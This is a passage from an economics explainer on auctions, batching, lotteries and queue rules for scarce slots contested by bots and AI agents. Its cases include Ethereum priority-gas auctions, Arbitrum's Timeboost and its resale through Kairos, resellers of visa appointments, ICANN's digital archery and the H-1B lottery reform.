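The weakness is that an agent may never reveal its bid. It could commit to a bid of 100, wait to see whether its principal still wants the slot, and withhold the bid if not. The agent that bid 80 could also withhold its bid as a favour to the first, which would cut the price from 80 to 60. Operators can discourage both by taking a deposit that an agent loses if it doesn't reveal its bid.

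Encryption saves agents from sending a second message, but if the operator holds the only key, it can still read the bids. Threshold encryption splits the key among several organizations so that none of them can open a bid alone. Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025) note in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* that cryptographic protections of this kind often add complexity, delay and communication. These drawbacks matter more on an exchange that handles requests in milliseconds than at a clinic that can wait a minute.

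### Open bidding on Ethereum

For years, traders on the Ethereum blockchain competed through fees that everyone could see. A transaction waited in public until one of the network's miners added it to a block. Miners favoured higher fees, and a trader could replace a waiting transaction with a copy that offered more. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) recorded nine months of this bidding from six computers around the network, because the blockchain does not keep the bids that traders replaced.

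In November 2018, somebody offered to buy a token at ten times its market price, probably because of a typing error. Whoever sold to them first would gain about $267. Two bots sent 42 and 43 bids in under 14 seconds, starting at about 25 gwei per unit of computation (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency). The first bot won the auction within about five seconds, with a bid of 134.02 gwei against the second bot's 133.76. It paid about $5, and the second bot paid about $1.50 for a transaction that failed.

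The bots kept raising their bids for several seconds afterwards. The winner's last bid was 7,716 gwei, and the winner would have lost money if a miner had accepted it. Nobody knew exactly when the next block would come, so a bot had to hold the highest bid at every moment, and a bot that saw its rival's bid sooner could raise its own sooner.

Winners of contested auctions kept more than half of the revenue on average, and Daian and colleagues suspected that the bots were limiting their bids without any explicit agreement. The bots' fees went to miners, but the bots also invested in faster connections and filled the network with bids that never counted.

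Flashbots, an organization that develops auctions for Ethereum, later introduced sealed bids for bundles of transactions. Capponi and Zhu describe this as a way to reduce the open bidding wars and bring the profits inside the system.

*Fair Combinatorial Auction for Blockchain Trade Intents* (Canidio and Henneke, 2024) describes markets where customers say what they want to exchange and specialist firms called solvers compete through automated bidding to offer the best terms. Between 10 and 25 solvers typically take part, and the auctions handle more than $10 billion of trades a month. CoW Protocol, where Canidio and Henneke both work, built its business on comparing solvers' offers for a group of trades together. But they warn that the best offer for a whole group can leave one customer worse off than a separate auction for that customer's trade would.

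### Speed near the deadline

Speed is still valuable under sealed bidding when the prize appears shortly before the deadline. Schlegel models two bidders who learn of an opportunity at a random moment during a batch. Each values it at a random amount between 0 and 100, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. If both are certain to bid in time, each gains 16.7 on average. If one knows that its rival is too late, it can bid almost nothing and gain 50 on average. Both bidders therefore have a reason to pay for speed, so they can win opportunities their rival misses.

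Schlegel's conclusion that bidders spend all their expected gains on speed is too strong. Its last step uses a formula for the chance that a rival is faster, even where the formula gives more than 100%. Capping the chance at 100% leaves the bidders with a profit. Suppose batches last one second, and a bidder pays 0.9 to cut its delay to a tenth of a second or 1.9 to cut it to a twentieth. Each bidder then spends about 1.7 on speed and keeps about 14. The race continues on a much smaller scale, as it does in the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed.

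Bidding later can also help an agent that isn't trying to exclude anyone, because it gives the agent more time to learn what the prize is worth. Suppose a prize will turn out to be worth 110 or 90, and only one bidder can wait long enough to find out which. If the early bidder bids 100, the late bidder outbids it when the prize is worth 110 and lets it win when the prize is worth 90. The early bidder will soon learn to bid less. Moallemi, Pai and Robinson (2025), in *Latency Advantages in Common-Value Auctions*, studied this kind of auction with a minimum price and found that the seller still captures some of the value.

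A clinic appointment is easier to auction, because a patient usually knows well in advance what the slot is worth to them. The patient's agent therefore gains little by waiting until the last moment to bid.

### Selling a head start

An exchange can't easily hold an auction for each price gap because, unlike a clinic with a slot to auction, it doesn't know when the next one will appear. It can instead auction a head start over everyone else for a set period, which is called a time-priority auction. Arbitrum, the blockchain that used to rank transactions purely by arrival, began selling such a head start on 17 April 2025 under the name Timeboost.

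Each round of Timeboost lasts 60 seconds. For a round that starts at noon, traders can send sealed bids from 11:59:00 until 11:59:45, and Arbitrum uses the last 15 seconds to record the result. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A lone bidder pays the minimum price, which was 0.001 ether at launch, then worth less than $2.

During the round, only the winner can use an express lane. Arbitrum delays everyone else's transactions by 200 milliseconds but otherwise still handles transactions in order of arrival. If a rival's transaction arrives 150 milliseconds before the winner's, the winner's still goes first by 50 milliseconds. The winner mostly uses this lead to trade on price gaps between Arbitrum's exchanges and large exchanges elsewhere, such as Binance.

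An earlier design, from 2023, let each transaction buy its own head start. A trader who paid a fee F moved ahead by

g × F / (F + c)

where g is the longest head start on sale and c sets the price. If g is 500 milliseconds and c is 1, a fee of 1 buys 250 milliseconds and a fee of 3 buys 375. Traders pay whether they win or not, and a fast connection still helps because a trader with a natural lead can pay a smaller fee. Schlegel compared this design with a batch auction and found that they produce similar revenue when the longest head start is comparable to the length of a batch.

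Capponi and Zhu use the contest model to predict what a one-winner auction like Timeboost does to spending on speed. Traders send copies of a request, each with its own random delay. The auction winner sends w copies and has a head start of T. A losing trader's chance of getting the prize is then

own copies / all copies × e^(−w × T / average delay)

The second part is the chance that all of the winner's copies take longer than the head start. A loser's extra copy helps only when this happens, so losers send far fewer copies. The winner still has a reason to send several, but the total number of copies falls.

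Take the original four agents, with a prize of 100 for each, a cost of 1 per copy and an average delay of 100 milliseconds. Solving the model for two head starts gives these results:

| Head start | Auction winner spends on copies | Each loser spends | All four spend | Auction price | Each agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75 | 18.75 | 75 | None | 6.25 |
| 20 ms | 9.74 | 1.10 | 13.05 | 86.54 | 0.10 |
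| 200 ms | 1.87 | 0.13 | 2.25 | 97.72 | 0.01 |

*With no head start there is no auction, and all four agents spend the same. The model allows fractions of a copy.*

A head start of only 20 milliseconds removes more than four-fifths of the spending on copies. The operator then receives nearly all of the prize, because each agent bids the full difference between what it would gain with the head start and without it. Capponi and Zhu also find that giving the head start to several winners can reduce spending further when there are many traders.

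### Two studies of the same auction

To test the prediction, Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with Base, Optimism, Polygon and Avalanche, four blockchains that kept their ordering rules. Their data cover 17 February to 17 June 2025, two months on either side of the launch. When a sender submitted identical transactions within two seconds, they counted all but the first as repeats. They compared the change on Arbitrum after the launch with the change on the other four to allow for anything that affected all five.

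Repeated transactions on Arbitrum fell by about 0.70 standard deviations relative to the other networks, and revenue rose by about 0.7 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much a figure normally varies, so these results don't translate directly into a number of transactions. A second analysis, of Arbitrum alone, implies that repeats fell by 36% to 44% and revenue rose by 81% to 136%, depending on which other influences the analysis allows for. The lower figure in each range is only weakly significant.

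The revenue figure includes only fees from failed repeats and payments from the auction, not Arbitrum's other revenue. The count of repeats leaves out attempts that never reach the public record, such as a pending transaction that a trader replaces with a new version.

Messias and Ferreira Torres followed Timeboost for much longer, from its launch to 13 April 2026, and judged it far less favourably. Three participants won 99.74% of the rounds that had a winner. Two of them, Wintermute and Selini Capital, are trading firms, and the third, Kairos, resells access to the express lane. Of 48.5 million express-lane transactions, 30.49% failed. The failure rate across all Arbitrum transactions fell from 13.83% before the launch to 12.61% after it.

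Although the failure rate fell slightly, the number of failures a day rose by about 16%, because Arbitrum handled about 28% more transactions a day after the launch than in the preceding months of 2025.

Both studies can be right because a failed transaction is not always a repeat. If a trader sends ten copies of one request and only one succeeds, the other nine are both repeats and failures. If the trader instead sends one request for each of ten different opportunities and misses three, there are three failures but no repeats. An auction can lead traders to stop sending copies while they keep attempting trades that may fail. The high failure rate in the express lane also fits the model, in which the winner sends more copies than any loser.

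Messias and Ferreira Torres compare Arbitrum only with its own past, so they cannot tell whether failures would have risen faster without the auction. Capponi and Zhu can partly correct for this by comparing networks, but they have only one that adopted the auction and four that did not, and their data end eight months before resale came to dominate the market. The evidence that Timeboost reduced duplicate requests at first is fairly good, but neither study establishes whether the reduction lasted.

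The small number of winners does not prove that the auction failed. Six firms won most of the races on the London Stock Exchange, where nobody was selling a head start, and an auction is supposed to favour whoever can profit most from the head start. The small number of bids is a risk, because the price in a second-price auction depends on the runner-up's bid. Timeboost rounds attracted only 2.43 bids on average, so the price could change a great deal if one firm stopped competing.

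### Bidding on trades nobody has found yet

Traders have to bid for a Timeboost round before they know what opportunities it will bring. Mamageishvili and colleagues used data from August 2025 to estimate the winners' profits, valuing each trade at Binance's prices five seconds later. The correlation between winning bids and profits in the following minute was only 0.32 for Wintermute and 0.26 for Selini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Bids matched profits over longer stretches much better, so the firms seem to have recognized busy periods without being able to pick out the best minutes.

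One possible explanation is that the firms based their bids on the minute that had just ended. For the most heavily traded token pair, profits in a given minute were more closely related to the price paid for the next minute than to the price paid for that minute.

Wintermute paid about $342,000 for its rounds that month and earned an estimated $1.28 million from its profitable trades, or $578,000 after subtracting its losing ones. Selini paid $237,000 and earned an estimated $865,000, or $496,000 after losses. Arbitrum therefore collected between a quarter and three-fifths of the lane's estimated value. The theory assumes that traders know the average value of the prize and bid all of it, but firms facing this much uncertainty may bid cautiously.

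An auction held just before each trade would let firms bid with better information but would also bring back the advantage of bidding late. Timeboost avoids this last-second race by making all firms bid earlier, when they have to guess what priority will be worth.

### How a reseller lowered the price

In the clinic's auction, the first agent pays 80 because the second agent is willing to pay 80. If the agents with values of 80 and 60 stop bidding, the first agent still wins but pays only 40. Something similar happened on Arbitrum in February 2026.

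Kairos buys the express lane and sells access to it one transaction at a time. Its standard service collects requests for about 100 milliseconds and forwards them in order of how much they pay. It also sells a faster service, paid for outside the blockchain, to firms that trade on price gaps with other exchanges. On 12 February, Wintermute and Selini began using Kairos and largely stopped competing with each other in Arbitrum's auction.

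Öz, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, traced what happened next.

| Dates in 2026 | Minimum price (ether) | Rounds won by Kairos | Typical price as a share of the top bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 February | 0.001 | 1.4% | 62.7% |
| 12–18 February | 0.001 | 99.6% | 42.5% |
| 18–25 February | 0.0075 | 23.7% | Too few bids |
| 25 February–12 March | 0.001 | 78.4% | 14.8% |

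*Shares are of rounds that received at least one bid.*

After Arbitrum raised the minimum price on 18 February, only 194 of about 10,000 rounds in the following week received a bid. When Arbitrum lowered the minimum again, all three participants usually bid, but Kairos's median bid was 0.0182 ether, while Wintermute's was 0.0027 and Selini's was 0.0021. Kairos paid only a small part of what it had offered, so the number of bidders alone would overstate how competitive the auctions were.

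For several hours on 17 and 18 February, an unidentified bidder offered 0.00397 ether in every round, just below Kairos's usual 0.004. During that last day before the minimum rose, it won about 1% of the rounds it entered, but as the runner-up it set the price in 96% of them.

Öz and colleagues considered whether resale made the express lane more useful. A trader who wins a whole minute may need the lane for only part of it, and Messias and Ferreira Torres found that winners used it in about 11% of the blocks in an average round. A reseller could let other traders use the rest. But the same two firms stayed dominant, and their total trading profits hardly changed. This fits weaker competition better than more efficient use of the lane.

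The study can't show who kept the money that Arbitrum lost. Over the 40 days, Kairos paid about $151,000 in the auction and received only $8,000 in payments visible on the blockchain. Wintermute and Selini probably paid Kairos off the blockchain. There is also no evidence that the firms agreed to stop competing. Each may have found it cheaper to pay for single transactions. But a common reseller can weaken competition without any agreement, and so can AI agents that learn from repeated auctions. Several of the study's authors work for Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, or for Flashbots, but their findings are unfavorable to the auction.

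Resale also created a new kind of failure. Messias and Ferreira Torres found that about 41% of the transactions sent through Kairos failed. They reran six Kairos transactions from a single block, four of which had failed. Each succeeded when run alone at the start of the block, so the failures probably came from customers' trades interfering with each other. Selling priority to several agents does not help them all if only one can get what they are competing for.

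Öz and colleagues suggest making the winner pay its own bid, which can make it harder for bidders to hold the price down. Kairos would presumably bid much less than 0.0182 ether if it had to pay its own bid, so revenue would rise by less than the old bids suggest. They also propose a minimum price that moves with ether's volatility, since sudden price changes create most of the profits. This rule would have collected at least 80% of the total of the top bids from August 2025 to January 2026. That estimate relies on bids made under the old rule, and judging by the week of 18 February, traders may stop bidding when the minimum rises.

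### Who gains when waste becomes payment

Whether an auction leaves the principals better off than a race depends on what the operator does with the money. The clinic's four principals show why. If they raced for the slot under the original contest model, with values of 100, 80, 60 and 40 and a price of 1 per unit of speed, the results would compare with those of the auction as follows:

| Value of the slot | Chance of winning the race | Kept on average after the race | Kept after the auction |
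|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 23.9 | 20 |
| 80 | 36% | 10.5 | 0 |
| 60 | 15% | 1.3 | 0 |
| 40 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Clinic's income | – | 0 | 80 |
| Total | – | 35.7 | 100 |

The race wastes 51 on speed and loses another 13 on average because the slot often goes to someone who values it less than the first principal does. The auction avoids both losses, but none of the principals is better off, and three are worse off. The clinic gets the whole improvement, plus 16 that the principals would have kept in the race.

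Capponi and Zhu's model has the same consequence. The operator and the traders split a fixed prize, so when the auction raises the operator's revenue, the traders keep less. They spend money on bids instead of failed copies, and competition leaves them with less than before.

On Arbitrum, the organization of token holders that governs the network received the money, which totaled 2,443 ether (about $7.1 million) by mid-April 2026. Other users may benefit if the organization spends it on the network, or if fewer duplicates leave more capacity for them. However, every transaction outside the express lane waits an extra 200 milliseconds. The delay hardly matters for payments, but Capponi and Zhu found that traders without priority failed more often when they competed for the same opportunities.

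If the clinic shared its income by paying each of the four principals a flat 10.5, they would all do at least as well as in the race, and the clinic would still have 38 left. It would have to set the payment in advance, because paying a share of the final price would give losing agents a reason to bid that price up. A cash payment might also attract people who don't want an appointment, so using the income to lower charges or hire more staff might work better.

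Even then, the slot would go to the principal willing to pay the most. A wealthy patient with a minor complaint could outbid a poorer one in severe pain.

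## What works when the resource should not go to the highest bidder?

Patients' bids for the clinic's appointment depend on their wealth as well as their need. A speed race has a similar fault, because a faster connection costs money. Some public offices also can't sell what they hand out. IPP's *Allocation of online appointments* (2021), a French policy brief, explains that public offices give away appointments for driving licences and passports so that everyone has equal access. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) reports that some Chinese cities auction car licence plates, while others draw lots for them.

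An operator that doesn't want to use bids can still batch requests, then choose a winner at random or by a published priority, such as medical urgency.

### What a random draw gives up

Suppose the slot is again worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to the four principals. If each has one entry in a draw, the slot goes to someone who values it at 70 on average, which is 30 less than its best use. The race and the second-price auction between the same four principals compare as follows:

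| Rule | Average value to the winner | Spent on speed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 87 | 51 | 36 |
| Draw | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Auction | 100 | 0 | 100 |

*In the auction, 80 of what remains goes to the clinic.*

The race is more likely than the draw to give the slot to someone who values it highly, but the principals spend three times as much on speed as that improvement is worth. All four do better in the draw, where they keep 25, 20, 15 and 10 on average, compared with about 24, 10.5, 1 and 0 after the race. Even the first principal prefers the draw to the auction, where it keeps only 20.

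A draw is reasonable for routine check-ups, but it does badly when one principal values the slot far more than the rest, as when a suspected heart attack competes with check-ups. If the values are 100, 10, 10 and 10, the winner of a draw values the slot at 32.5 on average. In the contest model, the first principal would win a race about 90% of the time, and the four would spend less than 10 in total on speed. The winner's average value minus that spending would be about 82.

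The clinic can take urgent patients first and draw lots among the others. It can also give more tickets to patients who have waited a long time, as Hakimov and colleagues suggest. If a patient on the third day of trying has three tickets and three newcomers have one each, that patient's chance is 50% instead of 25%.

A priority rule changes what agents compete on. If a clinic takes urgent cases first, agents have a reason to describe every case as urgent, so the clinic needs evidence that they can't produce themselves, such as a doctor's referral.

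### How resellers profit from booking first

Hakimov and colleagues began their work after the German Foreign Office asked for help. At some German consulates, visa appointments were taken almost as soon as they went online, yet many of the people who had supposedly booked them never turned up. Resellers were using software to book the slots and selling them for up to $500 each. In China, resellers sold appointments at prestigious hospitals for up to 50 times the official price.

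Checking names did not stop resellers. A reseller books every slot under invented names. When a customer pays, the reseller cancels one of these bookings, the system puts the slot back online, and the reseller's software immediately books it again in the customer's name. Slots that the reseller can't sell may stay booked under invented names and go unused.

The German Foreign Office tried waiting before putting cancelled slots back online, but software can catch a slot whenever it reappears. Keeping the release time secret can even help resellers, because a program can check a website all day and most people can't. In the auction with a random closing time, by contrast, uncertainty made speed less useful. Hakimov and colleagues also considered deposits and cancellation fees, which make resale more expensive but may not end it when demand is high.

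One solution is to collect applications for a period such as a day, with one application per person, and then draw lots. A cancelled slot goes into the next draw, so a reseller can't pass it to a customer. If five people apply for four slots, each has an 80% chance. A reseller can only enter a customer's name in the same draw, so paying the reseller doesn't improve the customer's chance.

The method has to remove the advantage of speed and prevent transfers. If the office prevented transfers but still served whoever came first, people would pay the fastest reseller to book directly in their names. An AI agent that books for its principal offers much the same service, and an identity check would not remove its speed advantage.

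If the office used a draw but did not check names, a reseller could win most of the slots with invented applicants and sell them. FIFA, football's governing body, drew lots for 2018 World Cup tickets, but resale continued. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) notes that the method is unlikely to work where checking everyone's identity is too difficult, as at concerts and major sporting events.

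A reseller could still threaten to flood the draw with invented names unless people buy its service. But once one person has paid, flooding would reduce that customer's chance too, so the reseller does better to stop. The others then benefit without paying, and a single payment is unlikely to cover the reseller's costs. The office could remove the threat by charging a small deposit for each application and returning it when the applicant turns up.

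### Testing the draw against resellers

Hakimov and colleagues tested the two systems on 240 people in Berlin. Each group of six had one reseller and five people who might need an appointment, though in half of the rounds only three of them did. Four appointments were available in every round, each worth between 50 and 100 points to a person who needed one. The reseller could stay out or pay 150 points to enter and then set a price.

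Under first come, first served, a reseller that entered could take as many slots as it wanted before anyone else. Under the batch system, it could submit up to ten million applications. Each group played every combination of rule and demand for five rounds, then went through them all again. These are the results from the second time:

| Rule | People needing a slot | Resellers that entered | Reseller's average profit | Average gain per person |
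|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 22.8 | 30 |
| Batch and draw | 5 | 20.5% | −22.7 | 55 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | −20.3 | 55 |
| Batch and draw | 3 | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

*Profits and gains are in points per round. Resellers that stayed out count as zero.*

Resale was profitable only when slots were scarce and the reseller could book first. Even then, it earned less than theory predicted, partly because buyers rejected about a quarter of the offers priced below what the slot was worth to them. Hakimov and colleagues think these buyers may have been trying to discourage resellers from charging high prices or from entering at all.

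When five people wanted the four slots, about 90% of the slots were used under both rules. Resale was only slightly better at getting slots to the people who valued them more, even though those people are more willing to pay. In rounds where all four slots were used, with people ranked from 1 (values a slot most) to 5 (values it least), the average rank of those who got slots was 2.88 with resellers and 3.01 with the draw, compared with 3 by pure chance.

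Every group played first come, first served before the batch system, so resellers may have stayed out of the draw because they had learned that entering was risky. This probably wasn't the main reason, since most of them entered again when first come, first served returned. A more important limit is that nobody in the experiment raced, because the rules gave the reseller first choice. The results therefore show that a draw can make a speed advantage worthless, but not how much people would spend to get one. The figures come from the 2019 version of the paper, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2021.

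A batch system also leaves the office with a record of everyone who missed out, which helps it decide how many slots to add.

A waiting list would stop resellers as well, but people might join it long before they need anything. In Stockholm, where the wait for a rented flat has reached 20 years, parents put newborn children on the list.

### The time people spend in line

A queue also wastes time that people could have spent on something else. *Born to wait?* (Huang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) measured this loss in an experiment where people could either try to get an appointment or earn points by counting dots in pictures. In some groups, the people at the front of a queue got the slots after four minutes, and in others a lottery decided. A second four-minute period followed for any slots left over or cancelled.

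A slot was worth 500 points on average. The time loss in the table is what the group could have earned by counting dots instead of trying to book. The other loss comes from giving slots to people who valued them less.

| Group | Rule | Lost through poor matching | Lost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 3 slots | Queue | 85 | 979 |
| 5 people, 3 slots | Lottery | 59 | 54 |
| 7 people, 2 slots | Queue | 166 | 1,243 |
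| 7 people, 2 slots | Lottery | 147 | 101 |

*Points per group in each round.*

In the larger groups, queuing used up time worth about two and a half slots per round. It also did not direct the slots to the people who valued them most. Most people either left the queue within five seconds or stayed for almost the full four minutes, largely regardless of how much they valued a slot.

The published version of the study, Huang, Liu and Zhang (2025), is more favourable to queues on this point. It reports that the queue matched slots to people better than the lottery did, but the lottery did better overall once lost time was included. Telling people how long the queue was helped them coordinate, but they switched between tasks more often, which cancelled out the benefit.

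Huang and colleagues also tried a compromise in the groups of seven, allocating one slot by queue and one by lottery. Each person chose which to enter, and 54% to 59% chose the lottery. People who valued a slot more were more likely to choose the queue. Compared with a queue alone, the compromise reduced the total loss by 31% to 45%, while a lottery alone reduced it by 84%.

These savings would not carry over directly to AI agents, because waiting in a queue takes a program almost no compute. But if every agent can wait for days, the agent that joined first gets the slot, so agents race to join first.

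### From digital archery to a draw

In 2012 ICANN, which coordinates the system of internet names, abandoned a timing contest called digital archery while it was under way and later replaced it with a draw. ICANN had received 1,930 applications for new domain endings (the last part of an address, such as ".com"). It planned to process them in batches of 500, according to Computerwoche's *ICANN backflips on batching for new TLDs*, so some applicants would have had to wait much longer than others. ICANN had approved the contest in December 2011 to decide who went first.

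Each applicant chose a time in advance and then tried to click a button so that the click reached ICANN as close to that time as possible. The closest applicants would get priority. This rewarded a predictable connection more than a fast one. If a click always took 80 milliseconds to arrive, an applicant could click 80 milliseconds early and be exactly on time. If it took anywhere from 20 to 60 milliseconds, an applicant that clicked 40 milliseconds early could still miss by 20. Applicants therefore had a reason to pay for steadier connections and software, which would not improve the domains they were proposing.

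The plan met resistance as soon as it began. A registry company wrote to ICANN on 6 June 2012 and argued in a CircleID post, *ICANN Proceeds with Batching for Now* (2012), that batches were unnecessary. On 17 June the committee that represents governments at ICANN questioned both the batches and the archery. According to Loeb & Loeb's *gTLDs Application Process Derailed* (2012), the committee also warned that it could not advise on the applications that year. Four days later, ICANN announced that the director of the programme had resigned.

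ICANN suspended the contest on 23 June 2012, five days before it was due to close, when only about 20% of applications had a recorded time. Its notice, *Digital Archery Suspended* (2012), gave unexpected results from the timing system as the main reason. Independent analysis had found that the recorded times varied, partly because of network delays and partly because of the system itself. ICANN permanently ended the process by resolution on 27 June.

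The timing errors made the contest more random but not a fair draw, because an applicant with a steady connection could still have an advantage. An applicant that missed its target also could not tell whether it or ICANN had caused the miss.

ICANN took almost six months to introduce a replacement. *New gTLD hopefuls set aggressive targets for ICANN* (Murphy, 2012) reports that in August ICANN was still asking applicants how to order the 1,924 remaining applications. It held a draw in Los Angeles on 17 December. ICANN's *About the Draw* explains that California's Department of Justice had authorized the draw as a raffle.

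ICANN's *Prioritization Draw* (2012) allowed one ticket per application, which applicants had to buy in person for $100. ICANN combined the draw with a stated priority, under which applications for names in scripts such as Chinese came first, followed by the other applications with tickets. It sold 1,766 tickets for 1,917 active applications and gave the proceeds to charity.

The draw ran from one in the afternoon until shortly before midnight. A Chinese-script application for ".catholic" came first and Google's application for ".mba" came last, according to CircleID's *The Results of the ICANN Bingo Are In!* (2012).

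ICANN already had a list of every application, so it could easily limit each one to a single ticket. The draw decided only the order in which applications moved forward, not which ones succeeded. Applicants might have objected more to a draw for the domains themselves.

### When random order beats order of arrival

Batching requests and drawing a winner at random works best when an operator has several requests to compare at once. Some resources, such as public housing, become available one at a time, and people join a waiting list. The operator can serve the list in order of arrival or pick someone from it at random each time.

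Aldridge summarizes a result by Leshno (2022) that random order can do better than order of arrival because it evens out differences in expected waiting times. Suppose the next patient on a clinic's list can see doctor A now but would be better off with doctor B, who has one opening a week and four people already waiting. If the clinic goes by arrival, the patient waits five weeks for doctor B. If it picks at random and nobody else joins, the patient is equally likely to wait one, two, three, four or five weeks, an average of three.

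A patient who will accept an average wait of up to four weeks would settle for doctor A under the first rule and hold out for doctor B under the second. The average wait across all five people is three weeks under both rules. Random order makes the person at the front worse off, because they would otherwise have seen doctor B in a week, but it makes newcomers less likely to accept a poor match just because they arrived when the queue was long.

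Che and Tercieux (2023), in *Optimal Queue Design*, reach a different conclusion by also considering who may join the queue and what the operator tells them. As Aldridge explains, they find that an operator does best to serve people in order of arrival and tell them only what it recommends they do, not their place in the queue. A caller who would hang up on hearing that 20 people are ahead may keep waiting if told only that the operator recommends staying.

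Serving callers in order of arrival helps keep them in such a queue. A caller who has waited ten minutes knows they have moved closer to the front. If the operator picked callers at random, the caller would be no closer after ten minutes, and the long wait might mean that the queue was long.

Leshno considers people who might accept an item that doesn't suit them to avoid a long wait, whereas Che and Tercieux consider people who might leave a queue for a single service. Both take arrival times as given, so neither result supports first come, first served where agents can pay to arrive earlier.

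Breinbjerg, Sebald and Østerdal (2014), in *Strategic Behavior and Social Outcomes in a Bottleneck Queue*, model three people who choose when to arrive at a facility. Each wants service soon after it opens but dislikes waiting in line. In theory, the group does best when the facility serves the latest arrival first, because people then time their arrivals in a way that causes less congestion. Serving people in random order or in order of arrival does worse.

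However, serving the latest arrival first would be hard to use with AI agents. An agent could easily keep leaving and rejoining the queue to become the latest arrival, so the operator would have to recognize returning agents.

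## Can AI agents get around these rules?

Batching, random delays and lotteries leave little advantage in being slightly faster, but they can give an agent a reason to submit many requests. Such duplicate entries, where one principal uses several requests or identities to raise its chance of winning, are the most immediate problem with AI agents because programs are so easy to copy. Agents can also keep an auction's price down by not bidding against each other, and an operator can break its own rules.

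### Sending many copies

Suppose each copy of a request takes a random time to reach the clinic, exponentially distributed with an average of 100 milliseconds. The chance that one copy is still on its way after t milliseconds is e^(−t/100). If an agent sends k copies with independent delays, the chance that all of them are still on their way is

(e^(−t/100))^k = e^(−k × t/100)

A single request with an average delay of 100/k milliseconds would have the same chance, so the earliest of four copies takes 25 milliseconds on average. If the agent's rivals send S copies in total, each of the k + S copies is equally likely to arrive first, and the agent wins with probability k/(k + S). This formula holds for any pattern of delays, as long as all the copies leave together and none has a faster route.

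This is the same contest as before, except that the agents compete on copies instead of speed, so the four agents again spend 75 in total. If a copy costs 0.01 instead of 1, each agent sends 1,875 copies instead of 18.75, and the clinic has a hundred times as many requests to handle. The same happens in a lottery that accepts any number of entries.

Spending can go even higher when agents have to guess when an opening will appear. Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Timing Games*, study players who each choose when to send requests and how many to send. The prize appears at a random moment, the players learn of it only afterwards, and the first request to arrive after that moment wins. The expected number of requests from all players together lies between

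V/c − 1 and V/c

where V is the value of the prize and c is the cost of a request. For a prize of 100 and a cost of 1, that is 99 to 100 requests, so the players spend almost the whole prize and keep nothing on average. This is true even with two players, who would spend only 50 in the original contest. A clinic can avoid this kind of guessing by announcing each opening before it accepts requests.

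On Ethereum, random ordering encouraged bots to send copies of their transactions. In 2020 Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, put transactions that offered the same fee in random order. The Block's *'Backrunning' bots are driving up Ethereum transaction costs* (2020) reports that bots sent many identical transactions to raise the chance that one would land just behind a trade that moved prices. According to one researcher's data, they had spent about $2.5 million on fees by 20 July and $7.1 million by 12 August.

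Geth's developers switched to order of arrival on 29 July, but the change took effect only where miners installed it. Ethereum's *Transaction ordering*, a set of developers' notes, says that arrival order gave traders a reason to run large numbers of fake network nodes, which connected to as many other nodes as possible and passed on only their owner's transactions. Each trader then needed to send only one transaction, but traders were competing on speed again.

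### Charging for entries

A fee on every entry reduces the number of copies. In the contest model, if the clinic charges 10 per entry instead of 1, total entries fall from 75 to 7.5. The principals still pay 75 in total, but the clinic has far fewer requests to process.

*Themis Consensus Extension v1* (2026), a design for a blockchain exchange that handles transactions in random order, relies on such fees and charges for failed transactions too. An earlier version treated buying extra attempts as fair because anyone could do it. The newer version points out that this ignores differences in people's money and equipment.

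Some evidence suggests that fees work. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) measured the computation that speculative trading bots used on the Base blockchain as its minimum fee rose. Average daily use fell by 28% between October 2025 and February 2026, although other changes may have contributed.

The clinic could avoid charging honest applicants by making the first entry free and charging only for extras. If each of the four agents has one entry, a second entry raises an agent's chance from 25% to 40%, which is worth 15. A charge above 15 would therefore stop anyone from buying a second entry, and each principal would keep the full 25. But the clinic has to recognize when two entries come from the same principal, because otherwise it would treat each one as a free first entry.

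Refundable deposits are a weak deterrent to multiple entries. If the clinic refunds everyone who loses the draw, an agent that makes 1,000 entries with a $20 deposit on each ties up $20,000, but at 5% interest, waiting a week for the refunds costs it only about $19. The agent loses a deposit only when an invented name wins and nobody can use the slot, so the clinic also has to check names when patients arrive.

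A fee for unused slots discourages agents from booking spares. Suppose an agent books a second appointment that its principal has a 20% chance of needing, and that is worth 100 if needed. The spare is worth 20 on average, and the principal would pay the fee 80% of the time, so the fee has to exceed 25 for the booking to lose money on average. At that level, a patient with one booking and a 10% chance of missing it through illness would pay about 2.5 on average. The clinic could waive the fee for illness, but agents would then have a reason to report illnesses falsely.

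### One draw per person

The US lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign workers for specialist jobs, shows how much difference one entry per person can make. The law allows 65,000 of these visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. Any number of employers could register the same worker, and until 2024 each registration gave that worker another chance in the draw.

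USCIS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) changed this by entering each worker in the draw once, however many employers register them. If the worker wins, every employer that registered them can apply for the visa, so an honest second employer loses nothing. Each registration has to include a passport or travel document, and nobody can enter under two of them. USCIS first proposed to accept only passports, but added travel documents after objections on behalf of refugees and stateless people who cannot get a passport.

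| Lottery for fiscal year | Draw by | Fee | Eligible registrations | For workers registered more than once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Registration | $10 | 758,994 | 408,891 |
| 2025 | Worker | $10 | 470,342 | 47,314 |
| 2026 | Worker | $215 | 343,981 | 7,828 |

The registration figures come from *H-1B Cap Reached for Fiscal Year 2026 and Potential Process Changes Ahead*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, and the fees come from Nepyork's *USCIS Completes H-1B Initial Registration Selection Process*. Repeat registrations fell by 88% in the first year of the new rule, while the number of workers with a single registration rose from about 350,000 to 423,000. The fee had not yet changed, so it cannot explain that decline. It may explain part of the next decline in repeat registrations, when single registrations also fell by a fifth.

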